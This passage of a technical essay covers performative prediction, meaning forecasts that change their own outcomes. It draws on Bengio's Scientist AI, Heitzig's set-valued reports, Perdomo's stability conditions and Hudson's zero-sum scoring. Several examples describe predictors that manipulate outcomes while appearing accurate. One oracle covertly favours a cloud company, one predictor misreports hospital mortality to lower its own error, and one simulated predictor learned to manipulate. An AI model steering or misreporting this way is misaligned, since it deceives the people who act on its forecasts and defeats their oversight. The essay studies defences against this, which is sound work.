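A predictor's earlier forecasts can also distort later estimates of the baseline. Suppose that 70% of past founders received a forecast of 0.9, the rest received none, and 75% of all founders succeeded. A new predictor that learns from these outcomes without knowing who received a forecast will announce 0.75, which is neither the baseline nor self-consistent. If every founder later receives a forecast of 0.9, the success rate will rise to 90%. The new data will then not show the baseline, and the 90% rate will look like an ordinary fact about startups rather than an effect of the forecast.

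With a record of every report, an analyst can compare founders who received different forecasts. But the comparison is misleading if the oracle gave higher forecasts to better companies, so the analyst has to separate the effect of a forecast from the quality of the company that received it.

### The report as an intervention

Bengio and colleagues make this separation in their proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to predict events without having goals of its own. It treats each released forecast as an intervention, written do(report = q), in which something outside the normal course of events sets the forecast to q. An intervention can change the probabilities the predictor assigns to later events, but not those it assigns to past ones. Announcing 0.9 may attract investors, but it is not evidence that the founder has already built a good product.

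For example, half the companies in a group are strong, with a 90% chance of success, and the other half are weak, with a 30% chance. An earlier forecaster could tell them apart and announced 0.9 for the strong ones and 0.3 for the weak ones, but nobody acted on those forecasts. A new predictor learns from the records but cannot tell which companies are strong.

If the new predictor treats its own report of 0.9 as evidence, it infers that the company is strong and concludes that 0.9 is correct. The same reasoning would lead it to conclude that 0.3 is correct. Both forecasts appear self-consistent, even though forecasts have no effect on the outcome here. If it instead treats the report as an intervention, the chance of success is 60% whatever it announces, so 0.6 is the only self-consistent forecast.

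Heitzig points out that treating hypothetical reports as evidence gives a different result from treating them as interventions only if the predictor models the process that produces its reports. If somebody else supplies the hypothetical reports, the two results are the same.

In the Scientist AI, a component called the Predictor answers questions of the form "if the system announced q, how likely would success be?" For the founder, its answers trace out g. A forecast is self-consistent if

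q = Q(success | company, do(report = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. The Predictor has one answer to each hypothetical question, but the equation can have several solutions or none. For the founder it still has three. Treating the report as an intervention removes false solutions like those in the previous example, but it does not choose between 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to a separate program, the Scaffold, which must follow rules that people can audit. If there is no solution, the Scaffold can release a forecast that comes close to satisfying the equation.

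They also prevent a forecast's consequences from influencing the training of the Predictor that made it. Each training run uses a fixed set of data, so outcomes that follow a released forecast can enter only a later, larger set, as ordinary observations. This is meant to ensure that training never favours a Predictor because its forecasts made the world easier to predict. The later data will still reflect the earlier forecasts, so the next Predictor has to recognise their effects.

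This approach turns the problem of defining fundamentals into one of estimating g. The structural facts about a company determine the whole curve, including how people would react to forecasts the oracle never makes. But each company provides an outcome for only one announcement, and Heitzig lists how to estimate the unobserved responses as an open question.

Predictions that depend on actions instead of announcements avoid part of this difficulty. The founder could ask for her chance of success if investors provide a million dollars and if they provide nothing. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) finds that zero-sum competition between predictors can make honest answers to such conditional questions their best strategy. The tests used a toy environment, and the theory assumes all the predictors have the same information. Investors would still have to decide how to use the two answers, and each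 investor's decision might depend on what the others were likely to do.

Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. A predictor could learn from these how forecasts influence events in general, but it would still have to infer how a particular group of investors would respond. If it inferred a response of 0.9 to a forecast of 0.9 when the true response was 0.8, the forecast would be wrong from the start, and further corrections could take it down to 0.1.

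## Limiting a predictor's influence so that one stable prediction remains

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the machine-learning study of predictions that change their own data. It gives a condition that guarantees a response function has only one self-consistent forecast, so nobody has to choose among several. The condition limits the predictor's influence so that a second solution cannot arise, whereas McCallum's criterion and the Blanchard–Kahn conditions discard unwanted solutions.

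### Why retraining converges

Let θ be a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on an observation z. Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ). A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, so that θ = G(θ).

The condition depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is a bound on how far the data distribution moves when θ changes by one unit. This movement is measured in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that observations must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity parameter, γ, is a lower bound on how much the slope of the loss rises for each unit increase in θ, which makes the loss curve a bowl with a single lowest point. The joint smoothness parameter,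 β, is an upper bound on how much the slope changes for each unit of change in θ or in the observation.

Suppose that a company retrains two models, θ and θ′. At G(θ′), the average slope of the loss is zero on data from D(θ′). If data from D(θ) replace them, the observations move by at most ε|θ − θ′| on average, so the slope at G(θ′) changes by at most βε|θ − θ′|. To bring the slope back to zero, the company has to move from G(θ′) to G(θ), and each unit of that move changes the slope by at least γ. Therefore

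|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ)·|θ − θ′|.

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1 and retraining is a contraction, meaning it brings any two models closer together. Two stable predictions then cannot exist, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. Repeated retraining reaches the single stable prediction from any starting point.

Suppose a model predicts one number, θ, and outcomes then average 0.2 + 0.5θ. With squared error, (z − θ)², the slope of the loss is 2(θ − z), so β and γ are both 2 and the factor is ε, or 0.5. The best prediction for any set of data is the average outcome, so retraining from 0 gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on towards 0.4, halving the distance each time. Seven rounds remove 99% of the initial error. If outcomes averaged 0.02 + 0.95θ, the stable prediction would still be 0.4, but removing 99% of the error would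 take 90 rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail once ε reaches γ/β. If outcomes average 1 + θ, no stable prediction exists, because the average outcome is always 1 above the prediction. If they average 1 + 1.5θ, the only stable prediction is −2, but retraining from −1.9 gives −1.85, then −1.775, and moves further away each time. The stable prediction is unique but fails the E-stability test because the slope, 1.5, is above 1.

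### Diluting the oracle's influence

The average outcome of a yes-or-no event is its probability, so for the founder's oracle ε is the steepest slope of the response function g. The slope is steepest near p = 0.66, where raising the announced chance by one percentage point raises the true chance by about 1.33 points. The condition fails, as it must, because it would allow only one self-consistent prediction and the oracle has three (0.1, 0.8 and 0.9).

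Now suppose that the founder and her investors respond less strongly, so that the report's influence, s, is below 1. The steepest slope is then 1.33s, which is below 1 when s is below about 0.75. The table gives the self-consistent forecasts for two baselines.

| Influence, s | Steepest slope | Baseline of 0.40 | Baseline of 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
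| 0.75 | Just below 1 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 0.775 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.51, 0.69 and 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 |

The limit is stricter than necessary for some founders. For a founder with a baseline of 0.4, a second answer appears only when s reaches about 0.99. But an operator who does not know the baseline cannot safely choose a higher limit, because any s above about 0.75 allows three answers at some baseline.

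Keeping s well below the limit also makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the baseline. At full influence, an error of 0.02 could change the forecast by 0.8. With s = 0.5, the same error changes it by at most 0.03, and with s = 0.7, by at most 0.09.

The oracle's influence has to fall for each company separately. Suppose the oracle instead hides a quarter of its reports at random and investors respond fully to the rest. With a baseline of 40%, a forecast of 23% matches the founders' overall success rate. But founders whose investors read the report succeed only 17% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time, so the forecast is wrong for everyone who sees it.

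Engineers can also lower εβ/γ by adding a penalty to the loss (regularisation), which raises γ. If they add (p − 0.4)²/3 to the squared error, retraining leads to 0.23 again, because the penalty changes the best prediction in the same way as setting s to 0.75. But the penalty doesn't change how people respond to the forecast, so the true chance after the announcement is still 17%. The penalty makes retraining converge by excluding all three correct answers. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that extra regularisation can eliminate meaningful equilibria in this way.

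### Existence and the difficulty of finding an answer

A small ε is sufficient for a unique stable prediction but not necessary. For example, if the response is continuous and falls by three points for every point added to the forecast, ε is 3, but the response still equals the forecast at only one point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that at least one stable prediction exists for any finite ε if θ lies in a closed and bounded range and the loss is continuous and convex.

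Decisions based on a threshold can violate even this weaker condition. Some American schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Suppose a student has a 70% chance without help and an 85% chance with it, and the school helps anyone whose forecast is below 80%. Any forecast below 80% leads to help and an 85% chance, while any forecast of 80% or more leads to no help and a 70% chance, so no forecast is correct. A model retrained on the latest results would alternate between forecasts of 70% and 85% forever.

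A stable prediction can be hard to find even when one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, the search is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient method. The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model, but it concerns models with many parameters. For a single continuous probability, an operator who knows the response function can check whether a forecast of 0.5 would lead to an outcome probability above or below 0.5, keep the upper or lower half of the range accordingly, and repeat. Ten steps locate an answer to within 0.001.

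Randomising avoids both difficulties without any limit on ε. Perdomo did this for forecasts that affect only the outcome, and Farina and Perdomo (2026) extended it to predictions that affect any part of the data in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Picking at random from all the models such an algorithm has used gives a stable mixture, meaning no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

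Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is a no-regret algorithm for squared error. In the school example, its forecasts settle close to 80%. About two-thirds of similar students get forecasts just below the cutoff and receive help, and 80% of the whole group graduates.

Farina and Perdomo's definition of stability allows more than one solution. For example, an oracle that tosses a coin for each founder and announces 0.1 or 0.9 is stable. Its expected squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the best single forecast on the same data. The coin is a sunspot, so allowing mixtures can add arbitrary solutions to the existing ones.

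A unique answer is harder to guarantee when there are several predictors. Farina and Perdomo recount an earlier condition for companies whose models affect one another's data, which requires the squares of their individual factors, εβ/γ, to add up to less than 1. Four companies with a factor of 0.5 each violate this condition, although each would satisfy it alone.

### When the only stable prediction is the worst

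Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in *Outside the Echo Chamber* where retraining converges to the prediction with the highest possible loss. In a numerical version, an investor bets an amount θ, between −10 and 10, on a price movement z. Her loss is θ²/2 − θz, and her bet moves the price by z = 0.75θ. Here β and γ are both 1, so the factor is 0.75.

For a given price movement z, her best bet is z. If she starts with a bet of 8 and keeps adjusting to the latest movement, she bets 6, then 4.5, and eventually nothing. But once we include the effect of her bet on the price, her loss is −0.25θ², which rises from −16 to −9 to about −5 and reaches its maximum of zero at the stable point. A bet of 10 would have given a loss of −25, but she never discovers this because she treats the latest price movement as fixed each time she retrains.

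Miller and colleagues found that a stricter limit, ε below γ/(2β), makes the total loss convex if the distribution map satisfies a further condition. The company can then find the model with the lowest total loss by repeatedly adjusting its model to reduce that loss, but the resulting model may not be stable.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and loss-minimising models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is informative only when influence is weak. For a probability scored by squared error, L and γ are both 2, so the two forecasts are at most 0.1 apart when ε is 0.05. When ε is 0.5, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of possible forecasts.

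### Scoring a forecast by the outcome it causes

A proper scoring rule rewarded the counterfactual oracle for honesty because the oracle's hidden answers could not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) found that proper scoring rules generally fail to reward honesty when the prediction does affect the outcome.

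The failure can occur even if only one self-consistent forecast exists. Suppose an event has probability R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecast of p. The only correct forecast is 0.4, and its expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A forecast of 0 is wrong, because the event then has a 20% chance of happening, but its expected squared error is only 0.20. In general the expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.1p, so a predictor that minimises it forecasts 0, giving up some accuracy to make the outcome easier to predict.

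For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if the forecaster's influence is bounded, some proper scoring rules make the best report as close as we like to a self-consistent one. One such rule gives a report of p a score of e^(Kp)·(1 + K(1 − p)) if the event happens and e^(Kp)·(1 − Kp) if it does not. If reporting p makes the true chance R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the self-consistent report is 0.4 and the best report is 0.4 + 1/K. When K is 50, the forecaster announces 0.42 and the true chance is 0.41.

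Such a rule would be awkward to use because, with K = 50, a correct and certain "yes" earns about 5 × 10²¹ times as much as a correct and certain "no". Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule can achieve this closeness in general if an event has more than two possible outcomes.

### Stop-gradient training

Another remedy changes how the predictor learns from its score. Training usually adjusts a model by following the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. For a forecast p that affects its own outcome, the gradient of the expected squared error is

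2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)·(1 − 2p),

where R′ is the slope of the response function. The first term moves the forecast towards the probability that follows from it. The second rewards forecasts that push the event towards certainty. In the example, the two terms are p − 0.4 and 0.5 − p. They add up to 0.1 at every forecast, so training lowers p until it reaches 0.

Stop-gradient is an instruction in machine-learning software to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating the gradient. Applying it to the outcome probability removes the second term and leaves p − 0.4, so training stops only at the self-consistent forecast. Perdomo and colleagues' repeated gradient descent works the same way, taking one step on the current data, then deploying the new model and collecting fresh data. Ordinary training on a fixed set of past records also omits the second term, because changing the forecast cannot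 change the records.

Stop-gradient training removes a direct incentive to steer, but it does not determine which of several self-consistent forecasts results. In the founder example, it leads to 0.1 or 0.9 depending on where training starts, as repeated correction did.

The incentive can also return when engineers later choose between predictors. If they compare a predictor that announces 0.4 with one that announces 0, and keep whichever has the lower error when deployed, they will keep the one that announces 0. Reinforcement learning that rewards a predictor based on the eventual outcome has the same problem, because the reward includes the forecast's effect on that outcome.

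### Measuring and reducing sensitivity

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated bank that repeatedly retrained a model of credit risk. They used records of 18,357 people and assumed that applicants would change three of ten characteristics, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. Repeated gradient descent also converged for small values, even though all of them exceeded the theoretical limit for that method, which confirms that the limits are stricter than necessary. But the researchers chose ε themselves, so the simulation does not measure how strongly real borrowers respond.

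An operator could estimate the response by randomly varying the forecasts. To measure the slope of g near 0.66, the oracle could announce 0.61 to some founders and 0.71 to otherwise similar ones. Their success rates would be about 55% and 69%. Estimating the slope to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take about 35,500 founders. Many of them would receive forecasts the operator had reason to think were wrong.

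This experiment measures the slope in only one place, but ε is a limit on the slope everywhere. It would miss a sudden jump between two tested forecasts, so the operator also needs reason to believe that people respond smoothly. Experiments can more easily show that ε is too large than that it is small enough.

Miller and colleagues propose estimating the whole distribution map first, then choosing the model with the lowest loss under that estimate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating the map introduces its own error. If the estimate is good, the operator can search the whole range for self-consistent forecasts and no longer needs ε. The limit is more useful to an operator who knows roughly how strongly people can respond but not the shape of the curve.

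Changing how people use a forecast can reduce its influence. The school could replace its cutoff with help that decreases gradually from full at a forecast of 70% to none at 90%. Each extra point on the forecast would then lower the student's chance by 0.75 points. The only self-consistent forecast would be about 78.6%, and retraining would converge to it.

A bank's forecast influences a borrower partly because a high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could predict the risk of default at a given interest rate, so that the rate is an input to the forecast instead of a consequence of it. Customers might still change their finances to get a better prediction, and this influence is harder to remove.

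An oracle's influence can also grow after the operator has measured it. If investors rely on the oracle more after a run of accurate forecasts, s rises. For the founder with a baseline of 0.79, an increase in s from 0.75 to 0.775 is enough to raise the number of self-consistent forecasts from one to three. The operator would therefore have to keep measuring the oracle's influence for as long as people use the forecasts.

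## Deciding what to report when several self-consistent forecasts remain

An operator who cannot keep a predictor's influence below the limit has to decide in advance which self-consistent forecast the predictor will announce. As Heitzig warned, a capable predictor could use any freedom in this choice to steer events. Suppose an oracle came to prefer one cloud-computing company. It could announce a 0.9 chance of success for founders who rent that company's servers and a 0.1 chance for equally good founders who don't. About nine in ten of the first group and one in ten of the second would succeed, so the oracle's record would look accurate while investors' money went to the company's customers.

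Under a fixed rule, the oracle no longer chooses which self-consistent forecast to report, but someone still has to choose the rule, and readers may have to decide how to use the answer.

### Reporting a set of forecasts

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of one. The simplest requirement is that the true chance, after people read the set, lies inside it. This is too weak because {0.1} and {0.9} both meet it, so the oracle could still choose between them, and the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it but gives no information.

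The stronger requirement takes account of readers who narrow the answer down. A founder who reads "0.1 to 0.9" may decide to believe 0.9 and act on that. Let f(C) be the chance of success after people act on the set C, and let f(∅), the response to an empty answer, be the no-report baseline. Heitzig calls C strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The reported set must include every probability that would result if people acted on some part of it, so that it holds however they read it. It must exclude all other probabilities.

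Such a set can exist even when no single forecast is correct. In the earlier school example, the school helps a student after any forecast below 80%, which gives the student an 85% chance of graduating. Otherwise, the chance is 70%. Suppose that the school gives no help without a forecast and responds to a set of forecasts as it would to their midpoint. The set {70%, 85%} is then strongly self-consistent. The student's chance of graduating is 85% if the school acts on the 70% forecast, 70% if it acts on the 85% forecast, and 85% if it acts on both, since their midpoint is 77.5%.

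To show that a smallest such set always exists, let F(C) be the set of outcomes that acting on the parts of C can produce. Adding numbers to C adds new parts and removes none, so F(C) never loses a member. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution of F(C) = C for any rule with this property. For the proof, let M be the numbers common to every set C that contains its own outcomes, meaning that F(C) lies inside C. Since M lies inside each C, F(M) lies inside each F(C), and therefore inside M. Applying F again shows that F(M) also contains its own outcomes. M therefore lies inside F(M), so the two are equal.

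#### Building the founder's set

The oracle can find the smallest set by starting from the baseline and repeatedly adding the outcomes of every possible reading. For the founder, Heitzig assumes that people respond to the midpoint m of a set, but that a wide set unsettles them and pulls her chance towards 0.4. If w is the distance between the lowest and highest numbers in the set, and g is her response to a single forecast,

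f(C) = (1 − 0.6w)·g(m) + 0.6w·0.4.

The first stage contains only the baseline, 0.40. Acting on 0.40 leads to 0.31, so the second stage contains both. Acting on 0.31 leads to 0.23, and acting on the pair leads to 0.27, so the third stage contains four numbers. The next stage has eleven, the lowest of which is 0.17. If the process continues, the numbers fill the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered points above it, including 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40.

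The lowest numbers approach 0.10 but don't reach it in any finite number of steps. Heitzig therefore requires the set to be closed, meaning it includes any value its members approach. Otherwise the set would omit the equilibrium that repeated correction leads to.

The smallest set leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both are self-consistent, because every path from the baseline of 0.4 leads downwards. Heitzig's even-handed variant starts with the baseline and all three self-consistent forecasts, then adds outcomes in the same way, which gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

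Both rules treat success and failure symmetrically and leave the oracle no choice about what to report. But by Heitzig's formula, the founder's chance of success is about 22% if the oracle reports the smallest set and 41% if it reports the even-handed one. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, so a designer has to choose.

#### When the answer is an interval

Scattered points are awkward to report, so a designer may allow only intervals. Heitzig proves that the smallest answer is then the interval from the baseline to the equilibrium that repeated correction would reach, if two conditions hold. First, the response to single forecasts must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises. Second, announcing a set must never produce an outcome outside the range that its members would produce individually.

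The founder's example violates the second condition. Announcing any single number between 0.95 and 1 would give her a chance between 93.3% and 95%, but announcing that whole range gives her 92.7%, because the ambiguity unsettles people. Heitzig attributes the scattered points to this kind of overshoot. With these formulas, however, all the points lie between 0.10 and 0.40, where no set violates the condition. The gaps between the points remain unless the rule requires an interval, in which case the founder's answer is 0.10 to 0.40. That answer includes numbers, such as 0.35, that no reading of it would produce.

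A range that stops at the stable forecast nearest to the baseline can exclude the founder's actual chance. With a baseline of 0.6, the nearest stable forecast is 0.9, so the reported range is 0.6 to 0.9. If a founder then acts on 0.6, their chance is 0.54, which is outside that range.

The interval rule is still sensitive to errors in the baseline. If people treat an interval as its midpoint, both of Heitzig's conditions hold. A baseline of 0.79 then gives the interval 0.10 to 0.79, and the founder's resulting chance is about 35%. A baseline of 0.81 gives 0.81 to 0.90, and her chance is about 86%. The even-handed answer avoids this jump because it includes every equilibrium in either case, but it gives her less information.

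#### Who chooses from the set

Reporting a range leaves the choice of forecast to whoever reads the answer instead of the oracle. An investor who hears "0.10 to 0.90" may settle on 0.90, and a newspaper that reports only the lower end may bring about 0.10. If another AI system summarises the answer for investors, that system gains the discretion Heitzig wanted to remove.

The set also depends on responses that nobody observes. An oracle that reports whole percentages can choose among 101 single forecasts, 5,151 intervals and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets, and each founder reveals the response to only one of these reports. Heitzig would train a network to predict the responses and leave the choice of set to a separate search, so that training rewards the network only for accuracy. But if the network mispredicts the response to a report that the oracle never makes, the set will be wrong and no outcome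 will reveal the mistake.

### Tie-breaks that people can audit

A single forecast is easier to use than a set. In the Scientist AI design, the Scaffold program selects one using auditable rules. Bengio and colleagues suggest several criteria, including how closely a forecast satisfies the self-consistency equation, calibration on a fixed set of past data, and the predicted probability of harm.

The first criterion uses the residual, the gap between a forecast and the outcome expected after announcing it. The residual is zero for all three of the founder's candidates, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Small errors in the estimated response function could make one candidate's residual smaller than the others, but only by accident.

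The residual does distinguish between candidate forecasts when none is self-consistent, but choosing the smallest residual can have unintended effects. Suppose a student has a 78% chance of graduating without help and a 95% chance with it, and the school again helps anyone whose forecast is below 80%. A forecast of 80% leads to no help and is wrong by two points. A forecast just below 80% leads to help and is wrong by about 15 points. Choosing the forecast with the smaller residual therefore lowers the student's chance of graduating by 17 percentage points.

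Calibration can favour whichever forecast an earlier oracle happened to make. If that oracle always announced 0.9, past data show that the event happens 90% of the time after a forecast of 0.9, but contain no evidence about what happens after a forecast of 0.1. A rule that prefers well-tested forecasts would therefore keep selecting 0.9, even if the earlier oracle had picked it arbitrarily.

Choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm separates the candidates, but it requires the value judgements that Heitzig's rule avoids. Suppose that investors give the company $1 million after a forecast of 0.1 and $10 million after a forecast of 0.9. If the designer defines harm as the company's failure, the probability of harm is 90% after the first forecast and 10% after the second, so the Scaffold announces 0.9. If the designer defines harm as investors losing more than $5 million, the probability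 is zero after the first forecast and 10% after the second, so the Scaffold announces 0.1.

Whoever defines harm therefore chooses the founder's forecast. Bengio and colleagues accept this and regard the definition as a very difficult normative decision that people should make. An auditor can read a written definition and object to it, but the probabilities of harm are harder to check because they include the consequences of forecasts that the Scaffold rejects and so never announces.

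### Predicting the result of each action

Conditional predictions, such as the founder's chance of success for each amount of money invested, avoid part of the problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that if a forecast is conditional on variables that separate it from the outcome, the correct answer no longer depends on the forecast. However, classical proper scoring rules still fail to reward correct forecasts, the paper finds.

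An example from Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows why. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying in intensive care, or 20% if they receive extra care. An honest predictor reports both figures, and the hospital provides the extra care. The predictor's expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it instead claims that 95% would die with extra care, the hospital withholds that care and 90% die, as predicted. Its expected squared error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The hospital never discovers the lie, because it can check predictions only for the action it takes.

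Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if there is only one predictor and the decision-maker always takes the best action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem. Hudson solves it with two or more predictors by scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Making patients easier to predict raises every predictor's accuracy equally, so none of them gains from it.

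Suppose that two predictors both report 95% mortality with extra care, and that the hospital acts on the most favourable prediction for each action. If one switches to its honest estimate of 20%, the hospital provides the care. The honest predictor then has an expected error of 0.16, against about 0.72 for its rival, so its score rises from zero to about 0.56. Both reporting 95% is therefore not an equilibrium. Hudson proved that under zero-sum scoring the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that no other scoring rule that treats outcomes alike can achieve this, so designers should not expect the incentive to arise unless they design for it.

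The rule gives a weaker incentive for honesty about actions that are not taken. Both predictors could say that 60% of patients would die without extra care, instead of the true 90%, and the hospital would still provide the care. A decision-maker who wants accurate figures for several acceptable actions can sometimes choose at random among only those actions, which makes honesty about all of them strictly better for the predictors.

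Hudson tested zero-sum training in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training deliberately rewarded predictors for influencing the choice of action. Ordinary predictors became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results levelled off early. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy improved and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

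In a second experiment, Hudson started with a predictor that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training with two slightly different predictions from the same model removed more of this behaviour, and faster, than removing the reward for influence. This is encouraging for correcting existing models, but the simulation had one decision-maker and a complete list of actions.

In practice, lists of actions are often too coarse. "Investors provide $1 million" does not specify which investors or when, so the forecast can still influence those details. Adding details makes the list longer, but Hudson shows that the decision-maker can search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions.

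Under this method, the person who acts on the predictions makes the choice. That works well for a hospital. But if ten investors must each contribute $100,000, "everybody invests" and "nobody invests" may both be self-consistent, and the investors cannot tell from an honest prediction for each case which one to expect.

### Giving no answer

The oracle can also decline to answer, which leaves the founder with her baseline chance of 40% and the outcome to investors' existing expectations.

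The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues use to withhold harmful forecasts measures how much a forecast increases the odds of harm. Suppose harm means failure and the threshold is a doubling of the odds. Without a report, the odds of failure are 1.5 to 1. Announcing 0.1 raises them to 9 to 1, a sixfold increase, so the guardrail blocks that forecast. It would allow 0.9, which lowers the odds to 1 to 9.

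Several forecasts that each pass this test can still do serious damage together. Three releases that each multiply the odds of the same harm by 1.9 would together multiply them by almost seven. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole period of use. When the probability of harm is uncertain, Heitzig suggests that the oracle estimate a range for it and use the upper end to decide whether to release the forecast, withhold it or refer the case to a person.

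Applying the guardrail requires knowing the outcome both with and without the report, but we can observe only one of these for each founder. Investors may also take a blocked report as bad news, as in the earlier example of withheld forecasts.

### A procedure for designers and auditors

None of these rules lets the oracle pick freely among the self-consistent forecasts, but the designer's choice of rule can change the founder's chance of success from 10% to 90%.

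| Rule | Report | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | None | 40% |
| Smallest set | 0.10 to 0.26, and points up to 0.40 | 22% |
| Even-handed set | 0.10 to 0.90 | 41% |
| Lowest probability that the company fails | 0.9 | 90% |
| Lowest probability of a large loss | 0.1 | 10% |

A designer should therefore choose the reporting rule before seeing individual cases, and an auditor should be able to reproduce every report from that rule.

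1. Check whether one person or organisation will act on the forecast. If so, list its possible actions in detail and ask at least two predictors for the outcome of each, with zero-sum scoring.
2. Otherwise, estimate the outcome without a report and after every possible single forecast. Mark which estimates rest on observed cases and which are extrapolations.
3. Find all the self-consistent forecasts, and repeat the search with slightly different estimates. If one forecast remains throughout, report it, subject to step 6.
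4. If several remain, work out who gains and who loses under each. If the people affected can agree on a ranking, write it down as the tie-break, along with the definition of harm.
5. If they cannot agree, report a set. Use the even-handed version if a small error in the baseline would change which equilibrium the smallest set contains. Test beforehand how readers respond to sets, and publish the whole set wherever the forecast appears.
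6. Compare the chosen report with silence, and withhold it if it raises the odds of harm too much. Where silence is dangerous, as with a flood warning, agree on a different default in advance.
7. Record the estimates, the candidates and the reason for each selection. The auditor should rerun the selection from these records, change irrelevant inputs to see whether the report moves, and repeat the whole check whenever people start to rely on the predictor more.
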